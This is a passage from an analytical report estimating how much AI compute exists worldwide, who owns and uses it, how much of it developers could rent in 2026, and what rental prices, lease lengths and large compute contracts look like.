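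In a second method, Epoch's researchers look for AI datacentres in satellite images and building permits and estimate the compute at each one without using sales data. By September 2026, this survey covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, up from 26% in March, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* and the repost. It confirms that a large share of the chips in the sales data are in identifiable buildings. However, the percentages depend on sales data for the world total, and the survey provides little information about the smaller sites that must hold much of the remaining compute.

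Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 690,000 H100e in March 2026. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, with TPUs accounting for nearly 4 million. Meta had about 2.3 million. That leaves about 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, all of which run large cloud businesses.

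The owners of TPUs and Trainium chips are easy to identify, since Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed in this period. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI had to combine several kinds of evidence. Nvidia says that its largest cloud and internet customers provide about half of its datacentre revenue, but it doesn't give individual shares. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia had estimated these shares for 2024, and Epoch AI used capital spending to check whether they still held in 2025. For example, if Meta had continued to account for 11% of Nvidia's datacentre revenue, the proportion of Meta's investment that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. This seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

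Shares of revenue then have to become shares of chips, and the largest customers pay less per chip. If they account for a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by this factor:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the shares.

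CoreWeave discloses enough for a more direct estimate. It had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later, while its power capacity rose by 290 megawatts. That is about 1,470 watts per added GPU, including its share of the servers and network, a figure consistent with an H100 or H200. For 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the company was running 781,000 H100e at the end of that year and owned another 71,000 not yet installed, assuming it bought roughly the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

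Owners other than the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI hold about a quarter of all Nvidia compute, much of it probably in dozens of smaller neoclouds. Nvidia also reports "sovereign AI" sales, which made up 15% of its datacentre revenue in 2025. National governments promote these projects, but corporations own most of them, so adding the full 15% to the count of public supercomputers would overstate it.

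Counting only official sales, Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about 1 million H100e. Smuggled chips might raise this considerably. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 sold there officially since 2022. Even at the top of that range, all Chinese companies together would have about half as much compute as Google.

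### What five developers use

Because the leading developers rent compute or share it with a parent company, their use needs a separate estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
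| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Sum of medians | 6,127,000 | |

(The methodology behind the explorer has 635,000 for SpaceXAI, a difference too small to matter here.)

The figure for OpenAI has the best support, because the company disclosed that its datacentre capacity reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Converting this to compute requires an assumption about the chips. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt powers nearly 690 H100e. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, which gives about 1,210 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers, and estimates about 890 H100e per megawatt.

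The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or also includes cooling and other facility loads. The model assigns a 10% chance to the second possibility, which would mean OpenAI had little more than 1 million H100e. OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 provides a separate check. At that year's rental prices, that spending suggests about 1.64 million H100e by December, close to the estimate from power.

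The figure for Anthropic depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A rival's estimate is a questionable source, and this one fits poorly with reported spending. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, but 1.4 gigawatts is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its machines late in the year, or paid less for them because it uses many Trainium chips and TPUs. The New Carlisle campus had about 470,000 H100e by December, and Anthropic probably also used about 200,000 at an Amazon site in Mississippi. With the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere, a total of around a million H100e is reasonable.

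The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main AI research division, are closer to informed guesses. Besides 35% of the half that serves Google Cloud, the model assumes that DeepMind's models take 57% of the other half of Google's running chips:

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

The estimate of 1.58 million H100e for DeepMind is 46% of a running fleet of 3.42 million, although Epoch AI thinks any share from a third to two-thirds is plausible. Some of the evidence conflicts. SemiAnalysis attributed about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training and research alone. Adding the compute needed to serve Gemini to consumers would leave almost nothing for search, advertising and everything else outside the cloud business.

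Analysts who commented in mid-2025 thought that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs were used for recommender systems, which choose posts, videos and advertisements for each user. The model assigns the research division 52% of a running fleet of 1.72 million H100e and adds about 90,000 that Meta may have been renting from cloud companies.

### How large a share of the running chips this is

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the operational stock if chips take one quarter to install and 51% if they take two. Whether five developers were using more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 therefore depends largely on the installation delay.

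The 51% figure is probably a little too high, because a longer delay would also affect Google and Meta. With a two-quarter delay, only about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's would have been running. If the internal shares stayed the same, DeepMind's use would fall to about 1.26 million H100e and Meta's division's to about 0.84 million. The five developers would then have about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of 12 million.

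The individual estimates are also uncertain. All five would have to be at the bottom of their ranges for the sum to be as low as 4.3 million, or at the top for it to reach 8.8 million, and neither is likely. If the errors are independent, a reasonable range for the sum is about 5 to 7.5 million. With a one-quarter delay, that is about a third to just under half of the running chips. Epoch AI also thinks the five probably had less than half, though it treats these shares as tentative.

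The division has changed since December 2025. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's two Colossus datacentres reached about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, and about 1.1 million of that remained for SpaceXAI after Anthropic took over Colossus 1. No comparable estimate covers all five developers at a later date, so December 2025 remains the best date for comparing them with the rest of the world.

### What the other chips were doing

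Allowing for a one-quarter delay, about 9.9 million H100e were running outside the five developers' fleets. An estimated 0.74 million of these served Google's products outside DeepMind and the cloud business, and an estimated 0.83 million ran recommender systems and similar services at Meta. Chinese companies had perhaps 0.8 million running. Tesla reported about 120,000 in September 2025 for training, mainly for self-driving cars. Microsoft may have used as many as 440,000, not included in the figure for OpenAI, to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

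Those uses come to about 2.9 million H100e, so about 7 million have no public breakdown. Epoch AI suggests that their users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and companies that generate images and video or work on biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, on an unknown scale.

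These chips are already in use. Meta's recommender systems are large transformers, the same type of network as a language model, and they support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in the time people spend on Facebook and a 30% rise for Instagram videos. To get Meta to turn these models off, a developer would have to offer more than the advertising revenue they bring in. It could more easily outbid a small company testing an open-weight model on rented chips.

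The counts still give an upper limit on headroom. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 11% of the operational stock, with a one-quarter delay. If it had obtained every other AI chip in the world, its compute would have grown about ninefold. A tenth of the 7 million H100e without a known use would have given it a headroom of 1.4. The counts don't show how much of that compute its owners would rent out.

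### Public supercomputers

A forecast of outside capacity might include government supercomputers. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking that is the usual source on supercomputers, is a poor guide to AI capacity because it ranks machines by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Scientists need that precision for simulations of the climate or of nuclear weapons, but AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer.

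The table shows the difference for ten large public machines. The speeds come from the November 2025 TOP500 list, and the H100e figures use the same method as Epoch's counts.

| Machine | Main processors (approximate) | 64-bit speed (10¹⁸ operations a second) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 44,500 AMD MI300A | 1.81 | 44,000 |
| Frontier, United States | 38,000 AMD MI250X | 1.35 | 7,000 |
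| Aurora, United States | 63,700 Intel Max | 1.01 | 54,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 1.00 | 24,000 |
| Fugaku, Japan | 159,000 Fujitsu A64FX | 0.44 | 2,000 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,800 Nvidia GH200 | 0.43 | 11,000 |
| LUMI, Finland | 11,900 AMD MI250X | 0.38 | 2,000 |
| Leonardo, Italy | 13,800 Nvidia A100 | 0.24 | 4,000 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 Nvidia GH200 | 0.22 | 5,000 |
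| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | 0.15 | 6,000 |
| Total | | | about 160,000 |

Frontier ranks above JUPITER on the TOP500 but has less than a third of its 8-bit speed. Fugaku, which led the list in 2020 and 2021, has less AI capacity than Isambard-AI, although its 64-bit speed is twice as high. The newest AI chips make the ranking even less useful as a measure of AI capacity, because Nvidia cut most of the 64-bit circuitry from its B300 to make room for low-precision arithmetic. A million B300s would have roughly the same 64-bit speed as Frontier but would count as about 2.5 million H100e.

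The list also leaves out most of the largest AI machines. Owners have to run the benchmark and submit the result, and a company gains little from interrupting a cluster's work to do so. Microsoft entered a system with 14,400 H100s, but xAI did not enter Colossus. Chinese centres have largely stopped submitting their newest systems. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a place on the list doesn't establish that a machine suits model training or that outsiders can use it.

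Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by collecting public reports on about 500 AI supercomputers. In their data, companies' share of total computing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. El Capitan, the largest public machine, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, which then contained 200,000 chips. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, and companies can keep their clusters secret more easily than governments can, so the true public share was probably well below 20%.

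The ten machines in the table have combined AI compute equal to 1% of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. This is less than Colossus 1 alone, which has about 280,000 H100e. There are many smaller public machines, such as MareNostrum 5 in Spain with 4,480 H100s, but even if they doubled the total, it would reach only 2%.

H100e may understate the capacity of some of these computers for inference, which often depends on how fast chips can read their memory. Frontier's MI250X chips read memory almost as fast as H100s, so by that measure Frontier is equivalent to about 36,000 H100s instead of 7,000. The same adjustment would nearly double the total for all ten computers, but that total would still be under 2% of the world's stock, so the comparison with company datacentres would change little.

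In October 2025 the US Department of Energy and Nvidia announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It would have about 250,000 H100e, more than the ten machines in the table combined. That is no longer exceptional for a private AI datacentre. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle had passed it by September 2025.

### Who gets time on public machines

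A company can't simply rent Frontier or El Capitan. El Capitan belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which uses it mainly for classified work on nuclear weapons. Frontier and Aurora are open to outsiders, but most of their time goes to the winners of INCITE, an annual competition that companies may enter. Applicants must show that their software can use a very large machine, and panels of scientists and computing experts review the proposals. The Department of Energy normally charges nothing if users intend to publish their results, but those who want to keep them private have to pay the full cost.

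The awards are large by scientific standards but small by those of AI companies. A project with a million node-hours on Frontier could run about 114 nodes continuously for a year. Each node is a server with four of the AMD chips, and the combined peak 8-bit speed of the 114 nodes is less than that of 100 H100s.

National programmes also give computing time to researchers who couldn't win such a competition. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation began as a pilot in January 2024, gives American academics and teachers time on public machines and credits donated by cloud companies. Britain offers time on Isambard-AI to researchers and smaller companies through calls for proposals. In Japan, the national research institute that runs ABCI sells companies time on it to develop AI, which makes ABCI one of the more accessible public machines for business.

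The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the European Union and member states, helps pay for the supercomputers JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo and receives a share of their computing time in return. Its 2021 regulation lets commercial users buy up to 20% of the Union's share. The Union paid for half of JUPITER, so the limit there is a tenth of the machine, or about 2,400 H100e. Small companies and start-ups can also get free time for research and innovation through the AI Factories programme. Neither route would add usefully to a leading developer's fleet of a million H100e or more.

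Running a commercial model on these machines would also be awkward. Users submit a job to a queue and wait, sometimes for days, until enough nodes are free. The job then runs for a limited period, often no more than a day. This works for simulations that can save their progress, and copies of an AI system could do self-contained research the same way. But a chatbot or coding agent has to answer customers at any hour, and most public centres don't promise continuous service or let users open compute nodes to the internet.

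A government could override these rules if it considered an AI project important enough. As a precedent for rapid reallocation, American laboratories, universities and companies formed a consortium in March 2020 that gave Covid-19 research priority on some of the country's largest computers. A government that did this for an AI developer would need to displace scientists and, on El Capitan, its own weapons programme. If every government in the table had given its machine to OpenAI at the end of 2025, the company's compute would have grown by about 9%, a headroom of 1.09.

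## How much of this capacity can be rented

Almost all outside capacity is in company datacentres, where a developer can rent only the chips that owners are willing to rent out. Epoch AI counts who owns chips but doesn't measure cloud rentals, so rentable capacity has to be estimated indirectly. Cassia King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started from Epoch's count of chips sold by the end of 2025 and subtracted those that were not for rent, which left about 9 million H100e. Other companies were already renting many of these chips, and prices and queues in 2026 suggest that very few were unrented.

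### From 20 million chips to 9 million

King wanted an upper limit on the compute that Chinese firms might be renting, so she had reason to leave doubtful cases in.

| Chips counted | H100e |
|---|---|
| Sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to firms that sell no cloud services | 16 million |
| Without the compute that frontier developers use at cloud providers | 11 million |
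| Commercially available to rent | 9 million |

The first subtraction removes about 2.3 million H100e owned by Meta, about 1 million owned by Chinese customers and about 0.6 million owned by xAI, which leaves 16 million. King lists the owners of the remaining chips as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and "Other". She doesn't name Amazon, but the total comes to 16 million only if Amazon's chips are included.

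The second subtraction removes 5 million H100e. King counted developers' datacentres that opened as late as May 2026, because new chips need at least three to six months of testing and commissioning. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using 4.5 million H100e in December 2025. If they kept the same share of the world's running chips as the stock grew to 20 million, they would have been using about 5.6 million by the spring, so King's figure may be slightly low.

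King's final figure implies that another 2 million H100e were not for hire. These were most likely in the "Other" category, which holds a little over 3 million. If all of them were, she treated less than half of the category as rentable, whereas Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of it.

### Testing the estimate

"Other" is the least certain part of the calculation. The total would be 11 million H100e if every chip in it were for hire, and just under 8 million if none were. Some of the chips may be in China illegally, and an American developer couldn't rent those. The category is also becoming more important. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its datacentre growth in the quarter ending January 2026, and by August they provided about half of its datacentre business (Estrada 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond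 hyperscalers*).

A larger problem is that the estimate includes chips the cloud companies use themselves. Epoch AI notes that the hyperscalers other than Meta rent out part of their compute. King subtracted the frontier developers' share, but Google also needs chips for search and advertising. That use would take roughly 1.1 million H100e if the split described earlier applies to everything Google owned. Microsoft may need another 0.4 million to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. Subtracting both amounts lowers the estimate from 9 million to about 7.5 million. The true figure is probably lower, because Microsoft and Amazon also run their own products on an unknown number of chips.

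Using sales figures makes little difference if the estimate refers to the spring of 2026, because about 20 million H100e were running by the end of March, as many as designers had sold by the end of 2025. For December 2025, the estimate is much too high. Assuming chips start running one quarter after they are sold, only about 80% of those sold were running then. Recalculating every step on that basis and removing Google's and Microsoft's own use leaves about 5.5 million H100e that were both running and for hire. A tenth of that would have given OpenAI a headroom of 1.3.

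All of these totals include chips that are already rented, and they give little information about who is renting them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes how a hyperscaler sometimes leases a whole cluster from a neocloud and then rents it to an AI developer, because lenders trust the hyperscaler to pay. A count like King's attributes these chips to the neocloud, though a frontier developer may be using all of them.

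### Rental prices in 2026

Most press reports of rising GPU rents are based on a few sets of figures, which measure different parts of the market. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis made public an index of one-year H100 contracts, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. Silicon Data, another research firm, has an index of hourly rents. *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cites that index via the hardware site Wccftech.

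The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published price data from Ornn Data in October. Both Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and a Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), rely on that publication. The last row of the table comes from a notice that Nebius, a large neocloud, sent to its customers. Some of them posted it on Reddit and X, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reported it from those posts.

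| Origin of the figures | Period | H100, per chip-hour | B200, per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 | |
| Silicon Data, hourly rents | January to August 2026 | Just under $2 to nearly $3 | Just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 |
| Ornn Data, rental prices | January to October 2026 | Up 35% or 54% | Up 120% or 111% |
| Nebius, on-demand list prices | Change on 1 October 2026 | $3.85 to $4.50 | $7.15 to $8.50 |

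The Ornn row has two values because the two reports disagree. For the H200, Asianet Newsable gives a rise of 160% and the Russian report 143%. Andreessen Horowitz also calculated how far each chip's rent was above what it would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years, and found gaps of 9% to 143%. The Russian report gives the same two numbers as its smallest and largest price rises, so its figures may be these gaps rather than price rises. In both versions, the rent for an H200 more than doubled and that for an H100 rose by at least a third.

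Price data for the first quarter conflict. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, Ornn's prices for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level before recovering in April and May. Over the same months, SemiAnalysis recorded a steep rise in one-year contracts. The difference may arise because posted prices often change only after the contract market has moved, as SemiAnalysis finds. Someone relying on a single index in March could have concluded either that chips were getting scarce or that there was a glut, depending on the index.

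Later company statements all suggest that capacity is scarce. According to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026), CoreWeave's executives told analysts on an earnings call that they had raised prices by 25% in July and by a further 10% before the end of September. Together, these increases come to about 38%. On the same call, the company said the quarterly price rise for its older Ampere and Hopper chips was 30% to 50%, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). The head of Crusoe, another neocloud, said in October that H100s cost more to rent than when they first became available in 2023.

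Rental prices in China in October were much lower than Nebius's list prices. One Beijing buyer offered 88,000 yuan a month for each H100 server, according to SMM's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. With eight chips to a server, that is about 15 yuan per chip-hour, or a little over $2.

### Queues, minimum orders and contract lengths

On-demand providers rarely change their prices, so a shortage shows up first as a lack of available machines. SemiAnalysis found that by the spring of 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip. Its staff tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, a tiny order for an AI developer. Half the providers they asked had nothing available, and most expected no chips of that generation to come off contract.

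New machines were scarce too. Lead times for Blackwell chips ran into June and July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some of the larger neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. Customers were competing for B200s at $14 an hour on Amazon's spot market, well above what Nebius would charge for guaranteed access in October.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest, since it sells rental data and helps AI developers find chips. But that work also lets its staff see offers and refusals that never become public, and the later price rises fit its account.

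Chips seldom come back on the market because rental contracts are long. SemiAnalysis divides rentals into short-term ones of less than three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and long-term deals of four or five years. AI developers dominate the long-term deals, typically renting 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Most large neoclouds want at least a one-year commitment and prefer two or three years. Smaller AI companies, which used to sign for one to three years, were trying to sign for more than four, and some agreed to pay over 20% in advance.

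The developers also rented on shorter terms to supplement their own clusters and renewed expiring leases. Some H100 renters renewed at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, though newer chips now do the same work more cheaply.

Providers expect the shortage to continue. Marc Boroditsky, Nebius's chief revenue officer, told CNBC on 21 October that the company would sell all the capacity it plans to open in 2027 and that 2028 might be similar, according to 고인원 (2026) of the Korean news agency Newspim. He cited a capacity auction held the day before, in which the price per megawatt had risen again. Boroditsky was forecasting sales rather than reporting completed ones, and he had an incentive to sound confident because his job is to sell this capacity and neocloud shares had just fallen sharply.

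Some capacity remained uncommitted. Nebius's agreement with Meta covers $15 billion of capacity that Nebius can either give to Meta or sell to other customers, although Nebius told investors that "everything we build with is sold", in a call quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Honeymoon Phase of Capacity*. In November, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that the company could immediately sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was holding some back, Gulf News reported. He didn't say how much.

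### What high rents do and do not show

High rents and long queues are good evidence that few chips are vacant. Providers with many idle machines would compete to fill them, as SemiAnalysis says they did before late 2025, when they had much more unsold capacity. Rents and queues are weaker evidence of what caused the shortage. The price of memory also rose several-fold, server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. So part of the increase in rents came from a squeeze on new supply rather than higher demand.

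Even when rents are high, a richer customer might still get capacity. When a provider auctions capacity, the highest bidder gets it and somebody else goes without. SemiAnalysis has also heard of companies subletting parts of their rented clusters. 聯合新聞網 points out that tenants who signed at fixed prices a year or two ago often pay less than the current rate, so they could profit from subletting if their contracts allow it.

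How much more a newcomer would have to pay depends on what the chips are worth to current tenants. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools can return five to ten times their cost, so rents could rise a long way before tenants gave up their chips. The firm is largely generalising from its own experience with coding agents. If most tenants do get such returns, they would match much higher bids, which would weaken Byrnes's argument that the developer of an AGI could outbid everyone. But tenants can't all be getting such returns, and those who use rented chips for experiments or for models that few people use would probably give them up first.

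### How quickly capacity becomes free

A simple example shows how much capacity might come up for renewal. Suppose that tenants have leased all 9 million H100e for three years each, with the end dates spread evenly over the 36 months:

9,000,000 ÷ 36 = 250,000 H100e a month

New chips add considerably more. If the world starts with 16 million H100e in operation and the stock triples in a year at a steady rate, the first month adds:

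16,000,000 × (3^(1/12) − 1) ≈ 1,530,000 H100e

The operational stock grew at about this rate in the first three months of 2026, from about 16 million to 20.2 million, or 1.4 million a month.

The figure of 250,000 is much too high, because lease end dates are not evenly spread in a market growing this fast. Very few chips were available to lease three years ago, so few three-year leases are ending now. The table compares the results for evenly spread end dates with those for a rentable fleet that has tripled every year to reach 9 million chips. This assumes that tenants lease every chip as soon as it is installed, and that each lease is followed by another of the same length.

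| Length of every lease | Renewals a month, evenly spread | Renewals a month, fleet tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 750,000 H100e | 390,000 H100e |
| Three years | 250,000 H100e | 30,000 H100e |
| Five years | 150,000 H100e | 3,000 H100e |

Real contracts mix these lengths, and the five-year deals cover a large share of the chips at neoclouds. So probably tens of thousands or low hundreds of thousands of chips come up for renewal each month, and existing tenants keep most of them.

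A developer that wants much more compute would need to get most of it from new chips. If King's proportion holds for these too, about 45% of the 1.53 million H100e added in the first month, or 690,000, would be for rent. A developer that rented a tenth of all such rentable additions would have a million more H100e after nine or ten months, plus the wait for unbooked capacity, which was about five months in spring 2026.

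Financing tends to keep new capacity off the open market. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes the "trinity" of capital, a datacentre and a committed customer that a neocloud needs before it can build. Lenders want a long contract first because it secures the loan, so a customer has often reserved the chips before they are delivered. Nvidia has begun to back some of this debt, which could let neoclouds build with fewer long contracts and leave more capacity for later customers.

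CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, reported 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September and contracts for 4.6 gigawatts in total (CoreWeave, 2026). The 2.9 gigawatts not yet active would support about 2.7 million H100e at the ratio of its 2025 fleet, and more with newer chips. But customers must already have reserved much of this capacity, because they had committed to pay CoreWeave $132.5 billion in future, over six times the annualised revenue it expected by the end of the year.

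### What a million H100e would cost

A million H100e would give a developer that already has 2 million a headroom of 1.5. At Nebius's October list price for an H100, renting them for a year would cost:

1,000,000 × $4.50 × 8,760 hours = $39.4 billion

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The list price is a poor guide to the cost of renting a million H100e, because it is meant for customers who rent small numbers of chips and can leave at any time. An order of that size is also larger than CoreWeave's entire fleet at the end of 2025. The table gives the cost calculated in other ways, counting a B200 as 2.5 H100e.

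| Basis | Price per H100e-hour | A million H100e for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, on-demand H100, October 2026 | $4.50 | $39 billion |
| Nebius, on-demand B200, October 2026 | $3.40 | $30 billion |
| SemiAnalysis, combined spot and contract price for an H100, undated | $2.82 | $25 billion |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $21 billion |
| CoreWeave, average revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $1.14 | $10 billion |

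The H100 price of $2.82 comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The last row converts a figure that IBTimes Australia quoted from Jim Chanos, an investor who bets against CoreWeave's shares. He put the company's annualised revenue at $9.2 million per average active megawatt, which agrees with its published accounts. CoreWeave had about 920 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025, which gives revenue of roughly $10,000 a year per H100e. This result is somewhat uncertain. Newer chips provide more H100e per megawatt, which would lower it, but recently activated machines may not yet be generating revenue, which would raise it.

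The fourfold difference between the first and last rows comes mostly from the date and length of the contracts. CoreWeave's customers made large, long commitments, many of them before rents rose. A developer ordering a million H100e in late 2026 would probably pay less than the list price but more than these customers do, perhaps $20 billion to $30 billion a year. It would also need cash at the start. A four-year contract at $2.35 an hour would total $82 billion, so a 20% advance payment would be more than $16 billion.

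The cost would exceed $39 billion if the developer wanted the chips at once. Buyers already struggle to find 64 chips, so an order for a million would push prices above current levels unless the provider could build new datacentres to meet it.

### Idle time on chips already let

Rented chips can still sit idle, and there are few public measurements of how often this happens. The most specific ones concern Alibaba Cloud, which rents out access to many AI models. Its researchers found that 17.7% of the GPUs in its model marketplace served only 1.35% of the requests, according to a press report quoted in *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*, a forum discussion. These GPUs held models that customers rarely called, and each handled on average about one-sixteenth as many requests as one of the other GPUs.

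Alibaba Cloud said it had cut GPU use by 82% by letting models share chips. If that saving applies to the rarely used models, which take up 17.7% of the marketplace's GPUs, it would free about 15% of the total. Other clouds may not see the same gain. One commenter suggested that the rarely used models were also much smaller than the popular ones, and a marketplace that keeps many models ready for unpredictable requests will have more idle chips than a company that runs one popular model all day.

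Estimates for other providers mostly rely on assumptions about idle time. When Epoch AI checked its count of CoreWeave's chips against the company's revenue, it assumed that customers paid for 80% of the available hours, at $2 an hour for Hopper chips and $3 for Blackwells. The result closely matched reported revenue, but this doesn't confirm the 80%, since lower prices and more hours sold would fit just as well. At prices 10% lower, customers would have been paying for about 92% of the hours. Even a reliable figure for hours sold wouldn't show whether customers were using the chips.

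A shortage can increase this kind of waste. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026, on-demand customers were refusing to give up their machines even after prices rose. Anyone who expects to wait months for a replacement has a reason to keep paying for a chip during a week when they have little use for it. A developer can use this idle time only if the customer sublets the chips or the provider is free to share them among customers, as Alibaba Cloud does.

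## What AI companies have rented so far

In the spring of 2026, when some buyers were struggling to find 64 chips, Anthropic rented an entire datacentre with more than 220,000 chips. The largest developers usually negotiate directly with cloud companies, neoclouds and sometimes competitors, rather than relying on the on-demand market. Their filings and announcements show roughly how much capacity they have obtained this way and how long they waited for it.

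### OpenAI and Anthropic as tenants

OpenAI has disclosed that the datacentres it used had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 gigawatts a year later and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Cloud partners own nearly all of this capacity, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public, are consistent with this. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the company-filings newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

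Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If a gigawatt costs OpenAI as much as it did in 2025, $50 billion would pay for about three times the 2025 capacity. This agrees with outside forecasts, cited by Epoch AI, that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027.

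Anthropic has published more detail because it had to file a prospectus before its shares began trading in November 2026. The table of its largest compute contracts draws on two articles. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) covers the original October filing, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amended minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

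| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, with some capacity in 2026 and more from 2027 | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, from 2027, on 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
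| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for breach or late delivery |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only for breach, late delivery or poor availability |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

These contracts come to about $644 billion. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic put its total commitments at about $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

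Most of the machines covered by these sums were not yet running for Anthropic. It has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but, as Sean explains, it pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $22 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year once all the capacity is running.

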